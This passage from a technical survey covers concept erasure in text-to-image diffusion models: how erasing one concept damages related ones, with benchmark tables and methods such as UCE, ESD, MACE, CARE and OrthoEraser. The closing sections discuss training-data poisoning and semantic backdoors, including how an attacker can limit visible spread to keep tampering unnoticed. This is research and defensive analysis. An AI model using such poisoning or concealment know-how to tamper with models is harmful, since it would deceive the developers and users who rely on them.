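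They also listed the 50 words closest to "garbage truck" in CLIP's text space, out of 3,000 common English words. The list begins sensibly with "truck", "vehicle", "waste", "pollution" and "bus". But it also includes "divorce", "opinion" and "yeah", and omits "car" and "boat". For "French horn", the closest word is "French", and "another" ranks above "instrument". Erasing "nudity" harmed "men", "women" and "person", but the list for "nudity" contains no word for a man, a woman or a person.

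These lists are evidence against using raw text similarity to choose what to check. They are weaker evidence against the algebra behind the text encoder view, which predicts how far a layer's output moves, not whether anyone can see the result. The model may well have changed how it draws "divorce", but that would be hard to see in a picture. The comparison for "nudity" is also less direct, because the team in this study erased nudity by training layers outside cross-attention. Those layers take their input mainly from the half-formed image, so the weights view would predict damage to pictures of people, whatever the text distances.

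### Similar and random concepts compared

The benchmark in Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), *EMMA*, uses the same 79 objects as Side Effect Evaluation but found far less damage. After each erasure, they tested 15 random objects and the five that ChatGPT judged most similar to the erased one. They did the same for art styles, with ten random styles. They used simple prompts such as "an image of a dog" and generated 30 images per prompt. For objects, the judge was a classifier trained on labelled photographs instead of CLIP. These are the percentages of images in which it still recognised a concept that the model should have kept:

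| Erasure method | Random objects | Similar objects | Random art styles | Similar art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 94.4 | 94.5 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| UCE | 93.4 | 86.0 | 39.7 | 30.2 |
| MACE | 91.6 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 58.1 |
| ESD | 87.8 | 74.6 | 31.3 | 20.0 |

Erasing an object mostly damaged similar objects. UCE lowered scores by one point for random objects and 8.5 points for similar ones. Erasing a style caused broader damage. ESD lowered scores by about 36 points for random styles and about 49 points for similar ones, so most of the harm to similar styles would also have affected a style picked at random. According to the classifier, the original model drew styles less reliably than objects, so part of this difference could be because styles are easier to damage.

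FMN, a fine-tuning method that Wei and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1, reversed the pattern. It barely erased its target objects, yet recognition of random objects fell from 92.9% to 75.0%, while recognition of similar objects fell only to 80.3%. A poorly controlled edit can damage a model in a way unrelated to the edit's target.

It is not clear why UCE scored 93.4% on random objects in this benchmark but 67% on prompts in Saha and colleagues'. The choice of judge can't be the whole reason, because Saha and colleagues' three question-answering models agreed with CLIP. The prompts don't seem to have been too hard to begin with, since the original model scored over 90% in both benchmarks. The most obvious remaining difference is that almost all of Saha and colleagues' prompts contain adjectives, which a model can ignore or misapply even when it still draws the object. If that explains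 the gap, tests with bare nouns understate the damage users would notice, because people usually type longer prompts.

How far the damage spreads also depends on the erasure method. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) erased each of 13 concepts in turn, using the other 12 as controls. Erasing "Van Gogh" changed pictures of churches as well as pictures in the style of Picasso. Gradient ascent and STEREO interfered the most with other concepts.

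### Look-alikes, varieties and pairs

EraseBench, the benchmark from Amara and colleagues, gives figures for individual concepts. Besides look-alikes and habitual pairs, it covers close varieties within a category, such as the latte and the cappuccino. Recognition fell more for these varieties than for look-alikes. With MACE, for example, it fell from 92.1% to 66.9% for varieties, about 25 points, compared with 19 for look-alikes. With Receler, recognition of varieties fell to 36.7%.

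These are some of the results for single concepts, as the percentage of images that CLIP recognised:

| Erased | Kept | Original | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Tiger | 100 | 94 | 90 | 86 |
| Cat | Lynx | 94 | 75 | 69 | 69 |
| Cat | Panther | 84 | 42 | 68 | 45 |
| Goldfish | Clownfish | 100 | 97 | 100 | 96 |
| Goldfish | Guppy | 65 | 32 | 39 | 24 |
| Ukulele | Violin | 100 | 76 | 97 | 74 |
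| Ukulele | Acoustic guitar | 96 | 43 | 78 | 47 |
| Goat | Sheep | 99 | 69 | 37 | 74 |
| Goat | Bighorn sheep | 99 | 80 | 96 | 78 |
| Lock | Key | 98 | 59 | 83 | 50 |
| Cup | Saucer | 87 | 79 | 80 | 74 |

Pictures of houses and hot-air balloons, by contrast, stayed at 100% under all five methods after the team erased "cat", "goat" or "seal".

The ukulele results fit any sensible measure of similarity, since a ukulele is closer to an acoustic guitar than to a violin in shape, name and use. The guppy and the panther look like further cases of fragility. Both started with lower scores than the other animals in their groups, and both lost about half their score or more under ESD and MACE.

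"Sheep" doesn't fit that pattern. It started at 99%, the same as "bighorn sheep", but UCE reduced it to 37% and left "bighorn sheep" at 96%. Under ESD and MACE, the two fell by similar amounts. A bighorn looks at least as much like a goat as a farm sheep does, so visual similarity explains the gap poorly. UCE changes only the matrices that read the prompt, and "sheep" may well be closer to "goat" in the text encoder than "bighorn sheep" is. The weights view predicts this kind of difference between methods, but this is one case, and Amara and colleagues report no text distances.

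Erasing "lock" with ESD took "key" from 98% to 59%, although a lock and a key look nothing alike. Association alone can't explain the damage, because a cup and a saucer go together just as regularly, and erasing "cup" lowered "saucer" by only eight points.

Upman and colleagues report another result that is hard to explain by similarity. After an existing method, AdaVD, erased Snoopy, the FID was 2.32 for "dog", 5.72 for Mickey Mouse and 6.07 for "legislator". By this measure, legislators changed more than Mickey Mouse, another cartoon character, and dogs changed least, even though Snoopy is a dog. But FID also depends on how varied the pictures are, so the ranking may reflect the variety in pictures of legislators more than their closeness to Snoopy.

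### Newer models

Damage was also local, with a few fragile exceptions, on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder from version 1.4. Saha and colleagues found that the average for kept prompts after UCE was nearly the same on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 (66.9%, 67.3% and 67.6%). Wang and colleagues' ESD experiment on FLUX also produced local damage, with a much sharper divide between neighbours of "dog" and unrelated concepts.

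Evidence on Stable Diffusion 3 is coarser. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* measures how thoroughly each method erases its targets and how well the model's other pictures match their prompts, as scored by CLIP. Its own method, CeFlune, erased 96.8% of targets and lowered the average score only from 25.4 to 24.8. ConceptPrune erased slightly more but lowered the score to about 15.2. A drop that large suggests widespread damage, and results like these can rule out the idea that damage on newer models is always local. But a single average can't show whether the damage was worse near the target, so it can't be used to test one measure of similarity against another.

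### How the judge can create the pattern

Classifiers are most likely to confuse neighbouring concepts, which is where these studies look for damage. In EraseBench, for example, CLIP recognised "seal" in 53% of the original model's pictures of seals, but in 68% after ESD was meant to have erased the concept and in 74% after UCE was. CLIP had probably been assigning many of the original pictures to a close alternative, such as "sea lion", and the edits changed which label scored highest. This is more likely than the erasures having taught the model to draw better seals.

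CLIP creates a more specific problem because it serves as both the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the judge in many of the tests. As a judge, it compares the embedding i of a picture with the embedding t of each label and picks the label with the highest cosine similarity. If all the vectors have length 1, the gap between the scores for two labels is

i·t₁ − i·t₂ = i·(t₁ − t₂) ≤ ‖t₁ − t₂‖

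When two labels are close in CLIP's text space, their scores for any picture are also close, so a slight change in the picture can change which label CLIP chooses. Text distance would then predict a fall in accuracy even if an edit changed every concept's pictures by the same amount. This could have inflated the trend in Nightshade's distance experiment, which also used CLIP as the classifier.

The damage also appears in measurements that don't use CLIP. Amara and colleagues used Gecko, which scores a picture using questions about its content, and found that the score for kept concepts fell by 3.4 points after UCE, 9.8 after MACE and 9.0 after AdvUnlearn. Wei and colleagues measured damage without CLIP and found more harm to similar objects than to random ones. These results don't establish how much of the exact shape of the decline with distance comes from CLIP.

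Fine-tuning can also damage pictures in ways that detection scores don't measure. Amara and colleagues showed 11 people 50 pairs of pictures of kept concepts, with one picture in each pair from the original model and the other from a model edited with UCE. People generally judged the original model's pictures better and less distorted, although UCE had the best detection scores for related concepts. A similarity measure that predicts whether a classifier still detects a concept may therefore not predict whether the picture is distorted.

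### A test with homonyms and look-alikes

Separating the explanations requires pairs of concepts for which text closeness and picture closeness disagree.

One kind of pair shares a word but looks quite different, such as "dog" and "hot dog", or "mouse" and "computer mouse". Phrases that begin with the erased word are even better, because the vector for "dog" is identical in "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a dog whistle", as with "green" in the broccoli and handbag prompts. Any change to how W_K and W_V treat that vector must affect both prompts. The opposite kind of pair looks alike but has unrelated names, such as a doughnut and a life ring.

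| Pair | If text closeness matters most | If picture closeness matters most | If overlap in the trained weights matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word, different pictures | Large damage | Little damage | More damage when training changes only W_K and W_V |
| Different words, similar pictures | Little damage | Large damage | More damage when training changes the other layers |

The predictions in the last column follow from what each layer receives. W_K and W_V receive text embeddings, while the others receive mostly image features. These predictions are only tendencies, because overlap also depends on the error signals. The test needs to be run with two sets of trainable weights, because a single method could make either of the first two explanations look right.

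The researchers would first need to measure both kinds of closeness on the original model and keep only the pairs where the two disagree, because CLIP may place some look-alikes close together despite their names. The original model also has to draw both concepts reliably, and about equally often, or fragility will distort the comparison. For example, a model that already puts a dog in its pictures of dog whistles couldn't be used to test that pair. The researchers should test each pair in both directions and record the size of the edit.

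Damage should be judged by a measure other than CLIP, one that captures gradual change as well as recognition. *AEGIS* (2026) suggests using the distance between noise predictions. Comparing two prompts in one model shows how far apart the concepts are, and comparing the same prompt in the original and edited models shows how far the edit moved that concept. The paper applies this measure to "nudity" and related words such as "naked" and "erotic". Applying it to homonyms and look-alikes would avoid the cut-off that makes an oboe seem so much more vulnerable than a trombone.

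Some of the necessary data may already exist. Saha and colleagues' list of objects includes "dog", "hot dog", "computer mouse" and "teddy bear", and they have generated pictures of each before and after erasures. Adding Wu and colleagues' measure, the average similarity between generated images, would allow a direct comparison of text similarity and image similarity on thousands of prompts.

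## Can an edit reach synonyms and spare neighbours?

Someone who erases "dog" usually wants "hound" to go too and "wolf" to stay. Researchers disagree about whether an edit can do both. Some think edits spread because the methods are crude, and that a better choice of what to change would confine the damage. Others think similar concepts share features inside the model, so removing one always removes part of the other. The overlaps that Wang and colleagues found inside SDXL's denoiser give the second view some support. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) agree in *OrthoEraser* that harmful and harmless concepts share features, but they argue that an edit can avoid the shared part.

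### Keeping the ordinary meaning of "dog"

This problem arose in customisation before it arose in concept erasure. DreamBooth's training prompts have the form "a V dog", where V is the rare string that names the user's dog, so each update also changes how the model responds to the plain word "dog". This causes the language drift described earlier.

Ruiz and colleagues counter this drift with a prior-preservation loss, which mixes the original model's own pictures of "a dog" with the user's photographs:

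L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ("a V dog"))‖² + λ E ‖ε′ − ε_θ(z′_t′, t′, τ("a dog"))‖²

In the first term, z_t is a noisy photograph of the user's dog. In the second, z′_t′ is a noisy version of a picture generated by the original model, and λ sets that term's weight. If the model's output for "a dog" begins to drift, the error in the second term grows and its gradient pushes the model back. The Imagen scores given earlier show that this reduced the drift but did not eliminate it.

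The loss works like a preserve list with a single entry. It protects the plain word "dog" but includes no pictures of wolves or cats. Adding a new dog is also easier than erasure in one respect, because the model can attach the new dog to the rare string. No such string is available when the aim is to remove "dog" and keep "wolf".

A customised model can also learn things that the user didn't want. If someone wears sunglasses in every training photograph, the model learns to draw sunglasses along with the person. Zeng, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Coffee*, let the user name the unwanted concept in words. They train only the CLIP text encoder and add a penalty to the usual loss:

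L_reg = |cos(v₀, m) − cos(v, m)|

Here v₀ is the embedding of the user's prompt before training, v is its embedding during training, and m is the embedding of "sunglasses". The prompt's embedding can move as long as its angle to "sunglasses" stays about the same.

The tests of Coffee used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and eight unwanted concepts, including sunglasses, a rifle and wine, with ten training images for each. The score is the average CLIP similarity between the generated images and the name of the unwanted concept. It was 0.047 before training, 0.118 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.059 with Coffee. IMMA, an earlier method that first trains the model to resist learning the unwanted concept, scored 0.089, although it did better than Coffee on cameras and smoking. Rewording the prompt after ordinary fine-tuning, as in "a person without sunglasses", didn't lower the score (0.122).

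Coffee failed when the prompt was "animal" and the unwanted concept was "tiger". Zeng and colleagues say the tiger fills so much of each picture that the ordinary training loss outweighs the penalty. The failure may also have happened because a tiger is a kind of animal, which makes the two concepts harder to separate than sunglasses and a person. To learn from these pictures without learning the tiger, the model would have to separate two concepts that share almost everything visible. We can't tell from a single failure which explanation is right.

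### The price of protecting a neighbour

The closed-form edit from earlier shows what protection costs. With embeddings of length 1 and M = 0.25 I, the edit shifted its target by 0.80 of r, the change the editor wanted, and shifted a neighbour at cosine 0.9 by 0.72 of r. Suppose the target is "dog", with embedding k, and the neighbour is "wolf", with embedding k′. The editor now adds a penalty of weight 4 on any change to "wolf":

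M = 0.25 I + 4 k′k′ᵀ, so M⁻¹ = 4I − (64/17) k′k′ᵀ

The two products in the formula become

kᵀM⁻¹k = 4 − (64/17)(0.81) ≈ 0.95

kᵀM⁻¹k′ = 3.6 − (64/17)(0.9) ≈ 0.21

Dividing each by 1 + 0.95 gives a shift of 0.49 for "dog" and 0.11 for "wolf". The penalty cuts the neighbour's shift by 85%, but also cuts the target's by 39%.

It does even more to synonyms. Suppose "hound" has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to both "dog" and "wolf". Its shift falls from 0.72 to 0.28, because much of what it shares with "dog" it also shares with "wolf". The editor can make up for this by listing "hound" as a second concept to edit, with the same r:

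| Concept | No protection | "Wolf" protected | "Wolf" protected and "hound" also edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Hound | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Wolf | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Both targets now move further, but so does the wolf.

In a single linear layer, an edit can always separate two embeddings that point in different directions, but the change must be larger the closer those directions are. To keep "wolf" fixed while moving "dog" the full distance, the edit must act only on the part of "dog" that is at right angles to "wolf". At a cosine of 0.9, that part is √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44, times as long as the full "dog" embedding. The change to the matrix must therefore be 1/0.44, or about 2.3, times as large as an edit that moves "dog" equally far without protecting "wolf". At a cosine of 0.99, it must be about seven times as large. The enlarged change also acts in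 full on any third concept whose embedding lies along the same part.

### Choosing a closer replacement

Another way to reduce the damage is to ask for a smaller change. Bui and colleagues tested whether replacing the target with something other than the usual empty prompt would do less harm. To erase the anchor concept in each of their five groups, they tried seven replacements: a synonym, two related concepts, a general term such as "dog", two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt.

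Replacing the target with an unrelated concept damaged other concepts about as much as replacing it with the empty prompt. Closely related replacements, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" and "moving van" for "garbage truck", did the least damage of any that still erased the target. Synonyms did even less damage, but only because they hardly changed anything. For example, a model trained to draw a "waste collection vehicle" when a prompt asks for a garbage truck still draws a garbage truck.

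The linear formula gives a simple reason for all of this. The choice of replacement changes r, which is W applied to the difference between the two embeddings, but not the fraction of r that each concept receives. For embeddings of length 1, a replacement whose cosine similarity to the target is 0.9 lies 0.45 away from it, and one at 0.1 lies 1.34 away. If W roughly preserves these proportions, the distant replacement makes r about three times as large, so every other concept shifts about three times as far. With a synonym, r is too small to change even the target's pictures.

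Adaptive Guided Erasure, the method Bui and colleagues built on these results, searches for the replacement automatically. For each concept c_e to be erased, it solves a minimax problem:

min over θ′, max over c_t: ‖ε_θ′(c_e) − ε_θ(c_t)‖² + λ ‖ε_θ′(c_t) − ε_θ(c_t)‖²

Here ε_θ is the original model's noise prediction, ε_θ′ is the edited model's, and c_t is the replacement. Training alternates between an inner step, which searches for the replacement that maximizes the sum, and an outer step, which adjusts the weights to reduce it. The outer step is meant to make the target produce the replacement's pictures while leaving the replacement's own pictures unchanged.

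The first term rules out synonyms, because the original model's output for a synonym is already close to what the target produces. The second term is large for concepts that the edit has damaged, which are mostly neighbours of the target, so the replacement is also a protected neighbour. On its own, the first term would lead the search to the most distant concept available, which was a poor choice in the team's own test. The method relies on the second term and its weight λ to keep the search near the target.

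The search covers blends of a few words as well as single words. For "nudity", it passed through words such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". The edited model drew fewer exposed breasts and genitals than models produced by other methods, but it was more likely to draw bare feet. Bui and colleagues attribute this to the strong association between feet and the chosen words. If they are right, the choice of replacement also determines which parts of a concept survive.

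### Widening the target to catch synonyms

A narrow edit can leave much of a concept in place. After an existing method, MACE, erased "airplane", a prompt naming the Antonov An-225, a giant cargo plane, still produced a plane. In *RealEra*, Liu, An and colleagues (2024) call this concept residue and try to remove it by erasing a whole region around the target.

They add random vectors to the target's embedding and keep the results that fall within set limits on L2 distance and cosine similarity. The edit maps all these points to a neutral replacement, but allows each a small offset because forcing them all onto one exact point damaged the model's pictures. They also sample points farther out and require their outputs to stay the same. They use both sets of points to solve for new W_K and W_V, then train a low-rank adapter to match the noise predictions as well.

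To see what each part contributed, they erased "automobile" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and added the parts one at a time. CLIP judged the images, and the other classes were the remaining nine in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs:

| Version | "Automobile" recognised | Synonyms recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8% | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| Closed-form edit | 3.4% | 22.7% | 98.9% |
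| Plus the adapter | 3.4% | 22.2% | 98.9% |
| Plus erasure of nearby points | 1.9% | 3.2% | 88.2% |
| Plus protection of distant points | 1.9% | 4.8% | 97.5% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 75.9% for synonyms in the original model, so the size of that drop is uncertain.)

Erasing the nearby points removed most of the remaining synonyms, but it lowered the average score of the other nine classes by nearly 11 points. Protecting the distant points recovered almost all of that loss, leaving the average just 1.4 points lower. This average doesn't show whether the edit spares neighbours, because only "truck" is really close to "automobile", while the other classes include a frog, a deer and a ship. If the whole loss fell on trucks, their score dropped by about 13 points.

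Over all ten classes, RealEra left 8.4% of synonym images recognisable, compared with 10.5% for MACE. It also kept 95.9% of images from the other classes recognisable, compared with 97.4% for MACE. RealEra therefore erased synonyms slightly better but preserved other classes slightly less well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that erasing associated concepts inevitably widens the edit.

Random sampling treats every direction alike, so it still can't reach "hound" without also reaching "wolf" if "wolf" is closer. TICoE, the method in *Beyond Text Prompts*, uses GPT-5 to write a few dozen phrases that describe the target, such as "gothic church" and "ancient stone church", and trains on random weighted averages of their embeddings. These averages stay within the region that the phrases span, so the edit can extend towards a distant synonym without affecting everything else at that distance.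 It will still affect a neighbour that lies between two phrases.

### Removing only what sets the target apart

CARE, the method from Upman and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model is generating an image. It builds on AdaVD, which stores the target's value vector t at each cross-attention layer and subtracts from every token's value v whatever lies along t. For a celebrity, t includes what is common to all faces, so CARE subtracts along a different direction, d:

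d = ((1/n) BᵀB + γI)⁻¹ t

v_new = v − g × (d·v)/(d·d) × d

The rows of B are the value vectors of n concepts to keep, usually six. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that those concepts use heavily, much as M⁻¹ does in the closed-form edit. The gate g is close to zero when v is unlike the target. Smaller values of γ give more protection.

Suppose the value for "dog" is (3, 1, 0) and the value for "wolf", the only concept to keep, is (3, 0, 1), with γ set to 0.2 and the gate fully open. Subtracting along "dog" itself turns "wolf" into (0.3, −0.9, 1), which removes most of it. CARE barely changes "wolf", to (2.97, −0.09, 1.08), and moves "dog" to (2.62, −0.08, 0.95).

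The new value for "dog" points in nearly the same direction as "wolf", because the edit has removed everything that distinguishes a dog from a wolf. At least in this toy case, CARE therefore replaces the target with a close relative, which Adaptive Guided Erasure does by design. That may be harmless for breeds of spaniel, but it could be a problem for celebrities if erasing one real person means drawing another.

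Upman and colleagues tested CARE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured erasure by the CLIP match between the pictures and the target's name, and damage by FID, which here reflects how far other concepts' pictures moved from the original model's. When they erased Bruce Lee, the match fell from 30.77 to 18.42 with CARE and to 20.67 with AdaVD. The FID for Tom Cruise was 5.89 with CARE and 13.11 with AdaVD. When erasing Van Gogh, CARE changed the pictures for Picasso, Monet and Caravaggio less than AdaVD did, but those for Andy Warhol slightly more. When erasing Melania Trump, CARE also did slightly more damage to the pictures of Anne Hathaway, which Upman and colleagues attribute to how much the target shares with the people to be kept.

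Their further tests give more evidence on whether close concepts can be separated. With γ at 0.05 or 0.10, the match for Bruce Lee stayed near 30, so the method spared other faces only because it erased nothing. At 0.20, the match fell to 17.19. The choice of concepts to keep mattered too. When the team protected people closely related to Bruce Lee, the match fell only to 22.88, so the erasure was weaker, as in the linear example. The FID for Tom Cruise also rose, from 6.53 to 9.98. The linear example doesn't predict that rise, but protecting people who resemble Bruce Lee may do little to preserve Tom Cruise.

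Shi and colleagues apply similar geometry to features inside the model. They find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a large set of features while using only a few at a time. They first identify the features that are more active for unsafe prompts than for matching safe ones. They set those to zero, run the altered activations through the autoencoder again, and record which harmless features change the most. They call these "coupled" and protect them:

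d* = (I − QQᵀ) d

h_new = h − λ d*

Here h is the layer's activation, d is the combined direction of the unsafe features, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the coupled features. The first line removes the part of d that lies in that span, so subtracting d* can't change the part of h that lies there.

The best value of λ was 3. Smaller values left unsafe content in the images, and larger ones changed the rest of the image. A value above 1 makes sense because removing the shared part makes d* shorter than d, so the edit has to be scaled up along the remaining direction.

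On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a nudity detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's images and 5 after OrthoEraser. Suppressing the same unsafe features without protecting the coupled ones left 17. The score for how well ordinary pictures matched their captions was 31.34 originally, 31.33 with protection and 30.87 without it. Suppressing only the coupled features left 604 exposed body parts and made ordinary pictures much worse, so the coupled features matter to harmless images.

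The most striking result, OrthoEraser's FID of 1.15 against 16.64 for the best older method, is less reliable. Shi and colleagues say they measure FID against the original model's pictures. But Bui and colleagues report an FID of 16.1, close to the older method's score, for the unedited model against real photographs. If the older methods' scores were also measured against photographs, most of the gap comes from using different reference pictures.

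These results show that an edit can work around some shared features, but they leave open whether it can spare close neighbours, because general captions such as MSCOCO's contain few of them. Prompts for swimwear or classical sculpture would be a much harder test for a method that erases nudity.

### The closest neighbours

*Beyond Text Prompts* has some of the few scores for individual neighbours. Its authors erased "tench", a freshwater fish, and "gun" in separate runs, then checked how often the model still drew related things correctly:

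| Erasure method | Goldfish, after erasing "tench" | Whale, after erasing "tench" | Camera, after erasing "gun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 98.2% | 97.8% | 92.5% |
| ESD | 75.9% | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| UCE | 59.6% | 75.6% | 87.3% |
| SPM | 74.1% | 88.9% | 86.4% |
| Co-Erasing | 48.2% | 60.0% | 39.7% |
| TICoE | 96.3% | 95.5% | 92.1% |

Of the methods in the table, Co-Erasing did the most damage and TICoE the least, though both use pictures of the target as well as text. TICoE uses its reference pictures at several resolutions, which is meant to help the model separate the target from things that share only its shape or setting. The difference between the two results is good evidence that some of the damage comes from crude methods rather than from anything the concepts must share.

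The test is small, though. The goldfish percentages are consistent with a sample of about 54 pictures, which would make the difference between TICoE and the original model a single picture. The team that designed the method also chose the neighbours. A carp would be harder to spare than a goldfish, whose colour sets it apart from a tench.

In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) studied the erasure of people. They argue that existing methods can preserve general scenes, but that preserving close peers, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama, "remains unsolved". In their tests, no method could use the peers during training, which is realistic because a developer can't list every celebrity.

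Their own method limits how far the target can move. A "push" loss applies only until the target's new keys and values are different enough from the old ones. A "pull" loss applies only while the target keeps less than 40% of its original similarity to a generic concept such as "person". This second limit is a percentage because the original similarity varies widely, from 0.13 to 0.88 among 50 celebrities.

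On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this method gave the best balance of erasure and preservation among the eight tested. Chatthee and colleagues measured preservation on 50 other celebrities or, for erased artists, 50 other styles. Their comparison disadvantages methods that normally train with a list of concepts to protect, because they gave those methods only the generic concept. An average over 50 celebrities can also hide serious damage to the two or three who most resemble the target.

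### Erasing more thoroughly

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* compares how well each method erased its target with how well other concepts survived. These are the average recognition rates for 13 erasures on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Erasure method | Erased concept | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 71.3% |
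| ESD, denoiser weights | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

The three most damaging methods are gradient ascent, the task-vector method and STEREO. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at drawing the target. The task-vector method first trains the model to draw the target more readily, then applies the opposite change to the weights. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the target back and erases those too.

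The paper's explanation is that UCE and ESD mostly redirect the prompt and leave the model's knowledge of the target in place, while gradient ascent and task vectors destroy some of that knowledge. For ordinary prompts, the extra destruction achieved very little. Gradient ascent reduced recognition of the target to 0.6%, only slightly below ESD's 1.0%, but lowered the other concepts' scores by another 18 points. It did make the target harder to recover deliberately. A developer who wants to stop determined users therefore has to accept more damage than one who only wants to block ordinary prompts.

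The paper also asks whether an ideal edit that erases Van Gogh's style should remove Edvard Munch's as well and, if so, whether erasing Munch's should remove Van Gogh's. It concludes that current methods can't offer enough control to produce whichever result a developer prefers.

### Several erasures at once, and newer models

Adaptive Guided Erasure has the best evidence for handling several concepts. It comes from the test, mentioned earlier, in which Bui and colleagues erased five of ten classes at once. These are the percentages of images in which the classifier's top five guesses missed an erased class or included a kept one:

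| Erasure method | Erased classes missed | Kept classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| Adversarial preservation | 96.1% | 79.9% |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | 95.7% | 95.6% |

The new method kept nearly everything it was meant to keep and erased only slightly less than adversarial preservation, the team's earlier method, so better engineering can prevent much of the damage from erasing several concepts. But the ten classes include a church, a parachute and a French horn, which have little in common. A developer erasing five breeds of dog and keeping five others would face a harder problem.

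CARE's results suggest that erasing similar targets together may leave one of them only partly erased. When Upman and colleagues used CARE to erase Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, the CLIP score for Mickey fell only from 26.57 to 22.55, while AdaVD lowered it to 19.93. Adding Spongebob as a third target left Mickey's score at 22.56. CARE still did less damage than AdaVD to images of dogs and legislators, but partly because it erased Mickey less completely.

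Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses text embeddings of 768 numbers, so an edit to W_K or W_V can satisfy at most 768 independent requirements exactly, counting both concepts to change and concepts to keep. A long preserve list makes the edit harder well before that limit, because the edit can use only the part of the target embedding at right angles to every protected embedding, and each new entry can make that part shorter. An editor therefore cannot protect thousands of neighbours individually and has to choose which ones matter.

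There is little evidence from newer models. Zeng and colleagues report that Coffee also worked on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it reduced similarity to the unwanted concept by up to 59%. Shi and colleagues applied OrthoEraser to FLUX.1 and to Show-o2, a model that handles both text and images. The detector found 213 fewer exposed body parts in FLUX.1's images and 76 fewer in Show-o2's, and the match between captions and pictures fell by no more than 0.03. Neither team measured damage to the erased concept's neighbours in these models.

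Chatthee and colleagues checked neighbours on FLUX, but for only three erased concepts: Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse. Their method left the targets recognisable in 1% of images, compared with 33% for UCE and 0% for ESD. They measured the change in other concepts with CMMD, a distance between sets of image embeddings, for which lower is better. Their method scored 240, UCE 268 and ESD 1,512. Their method preserved Donald Duck when it removed Mickey Mouse, while ESD changed him considerably. Its advantage over UCE was mostly that it erased the targets more reliably, as it disturbed other concepts only about a tenth less.

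## Does spread help or expose data poisoning?

Someone who erases a concept would rather not damage its neighbours, but someone who poisons a model's training data may want that damage, or may worry that it will reveal the poisoning. The two main studies of poisoning discussed so far both found that the damage spreads, but they disagree about whether this helps the poisoner or exposes the attack.

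Shan and colleagues count spread as a strength of data poisoning. Misleading samples for "dog" also damage results for puppies and huskies, so a company can't get around the problem by automatically rewording the prompt, for example to "big puppy". Adding detail to the prompt doesn't help either. After 200 poison samples for a concept, SD-XL failed on 91% of plain prompts for it and on 89% to 91% of prompts that also specified a setting, viewpoint, artistic style or colour.

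Wu and colleagues count spread as a weakness for the attacker. They consider an attacker who tampers with a model and passes it to a company that runs an image service. If the attacker planted an unwanted picture for "cat" and it also turns up for "dog", the company may notice and never deploy the model. Adding more poison samples makes the planted picture clearer but also makes the damage more obvious. In one case, FID on general captions rose from 40.404 for the original model to 46.80 with five poison samples and 160.26 with 50.

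### Disabling a concept or hiding a behaviour

The two teams disagree because they have different aims. Shan and colleagues want to deter companies from training on art without permission. Artists can ask companies not to use their work, through opt-out lists or instructions to web crawlers, but compliance is voluntary and hard to check. A model that can no longer draw dogs is a penalty for ignoring such requests, and it deters companies only if they know about it. Artists therefore need to hide the alterations only until a company has trained on their pictures, and visible damage to the model after that helps them.

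An attacker who plants an unwanted picture behind an ordinary prompt has to hide the effect itself for as long as the model is in use. Even this attacker wants some spread, because users word their requests differently. In Wu and colleagues' tests, "a photo of", "an image of" and "a picture of" a cat all produced the planted picture, with similarity scores of about 80% to 82%. Much like a developer erasing a concept, the attacker wants the change to reach paraphrases but not neighbouring concepts.

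Sparing the neighbours also weakens the attack. Wu and colleagues made a less conspicuous version of their attack, which lowered the worst FID from 91.853 to 49.375. Similarity to the planted picture fell by about 11% for the neighbour, "dog", as intended, but also by about 5% for the target, "cat". A defender can therefore treat visible spread as a sign of tampering, but a model without it may still be poisoned.

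The same tension affects backdoors, which are planted behaviours meant to appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. According to *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning may, unless constrained, also respond to prompts that match only part of that meaning.

### Many poisonings at once

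Several people may poison the same model without coordinating. Shan and colleagues found that two poisonings can both take effect. When one made "dog" produce cats and another made "fantasy art" produce impressionism, a prompt for a dog in fantasy art style produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style.

Larger numbers damaged the whole model. Shan and colleagues picked nouns at random and added 100 poison samples for each to SD-XL's training. They then measured FID and an alignment score, which is the CLIP similarity between each picture and its prompt:

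| Model | Poisoned concepts | Alignment (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-XL | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SD-XL | 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SD-XL | 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SD-XL | 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| AttnGAN, a system from 2017 | 0 | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | none | 0.20 | 49.4 |

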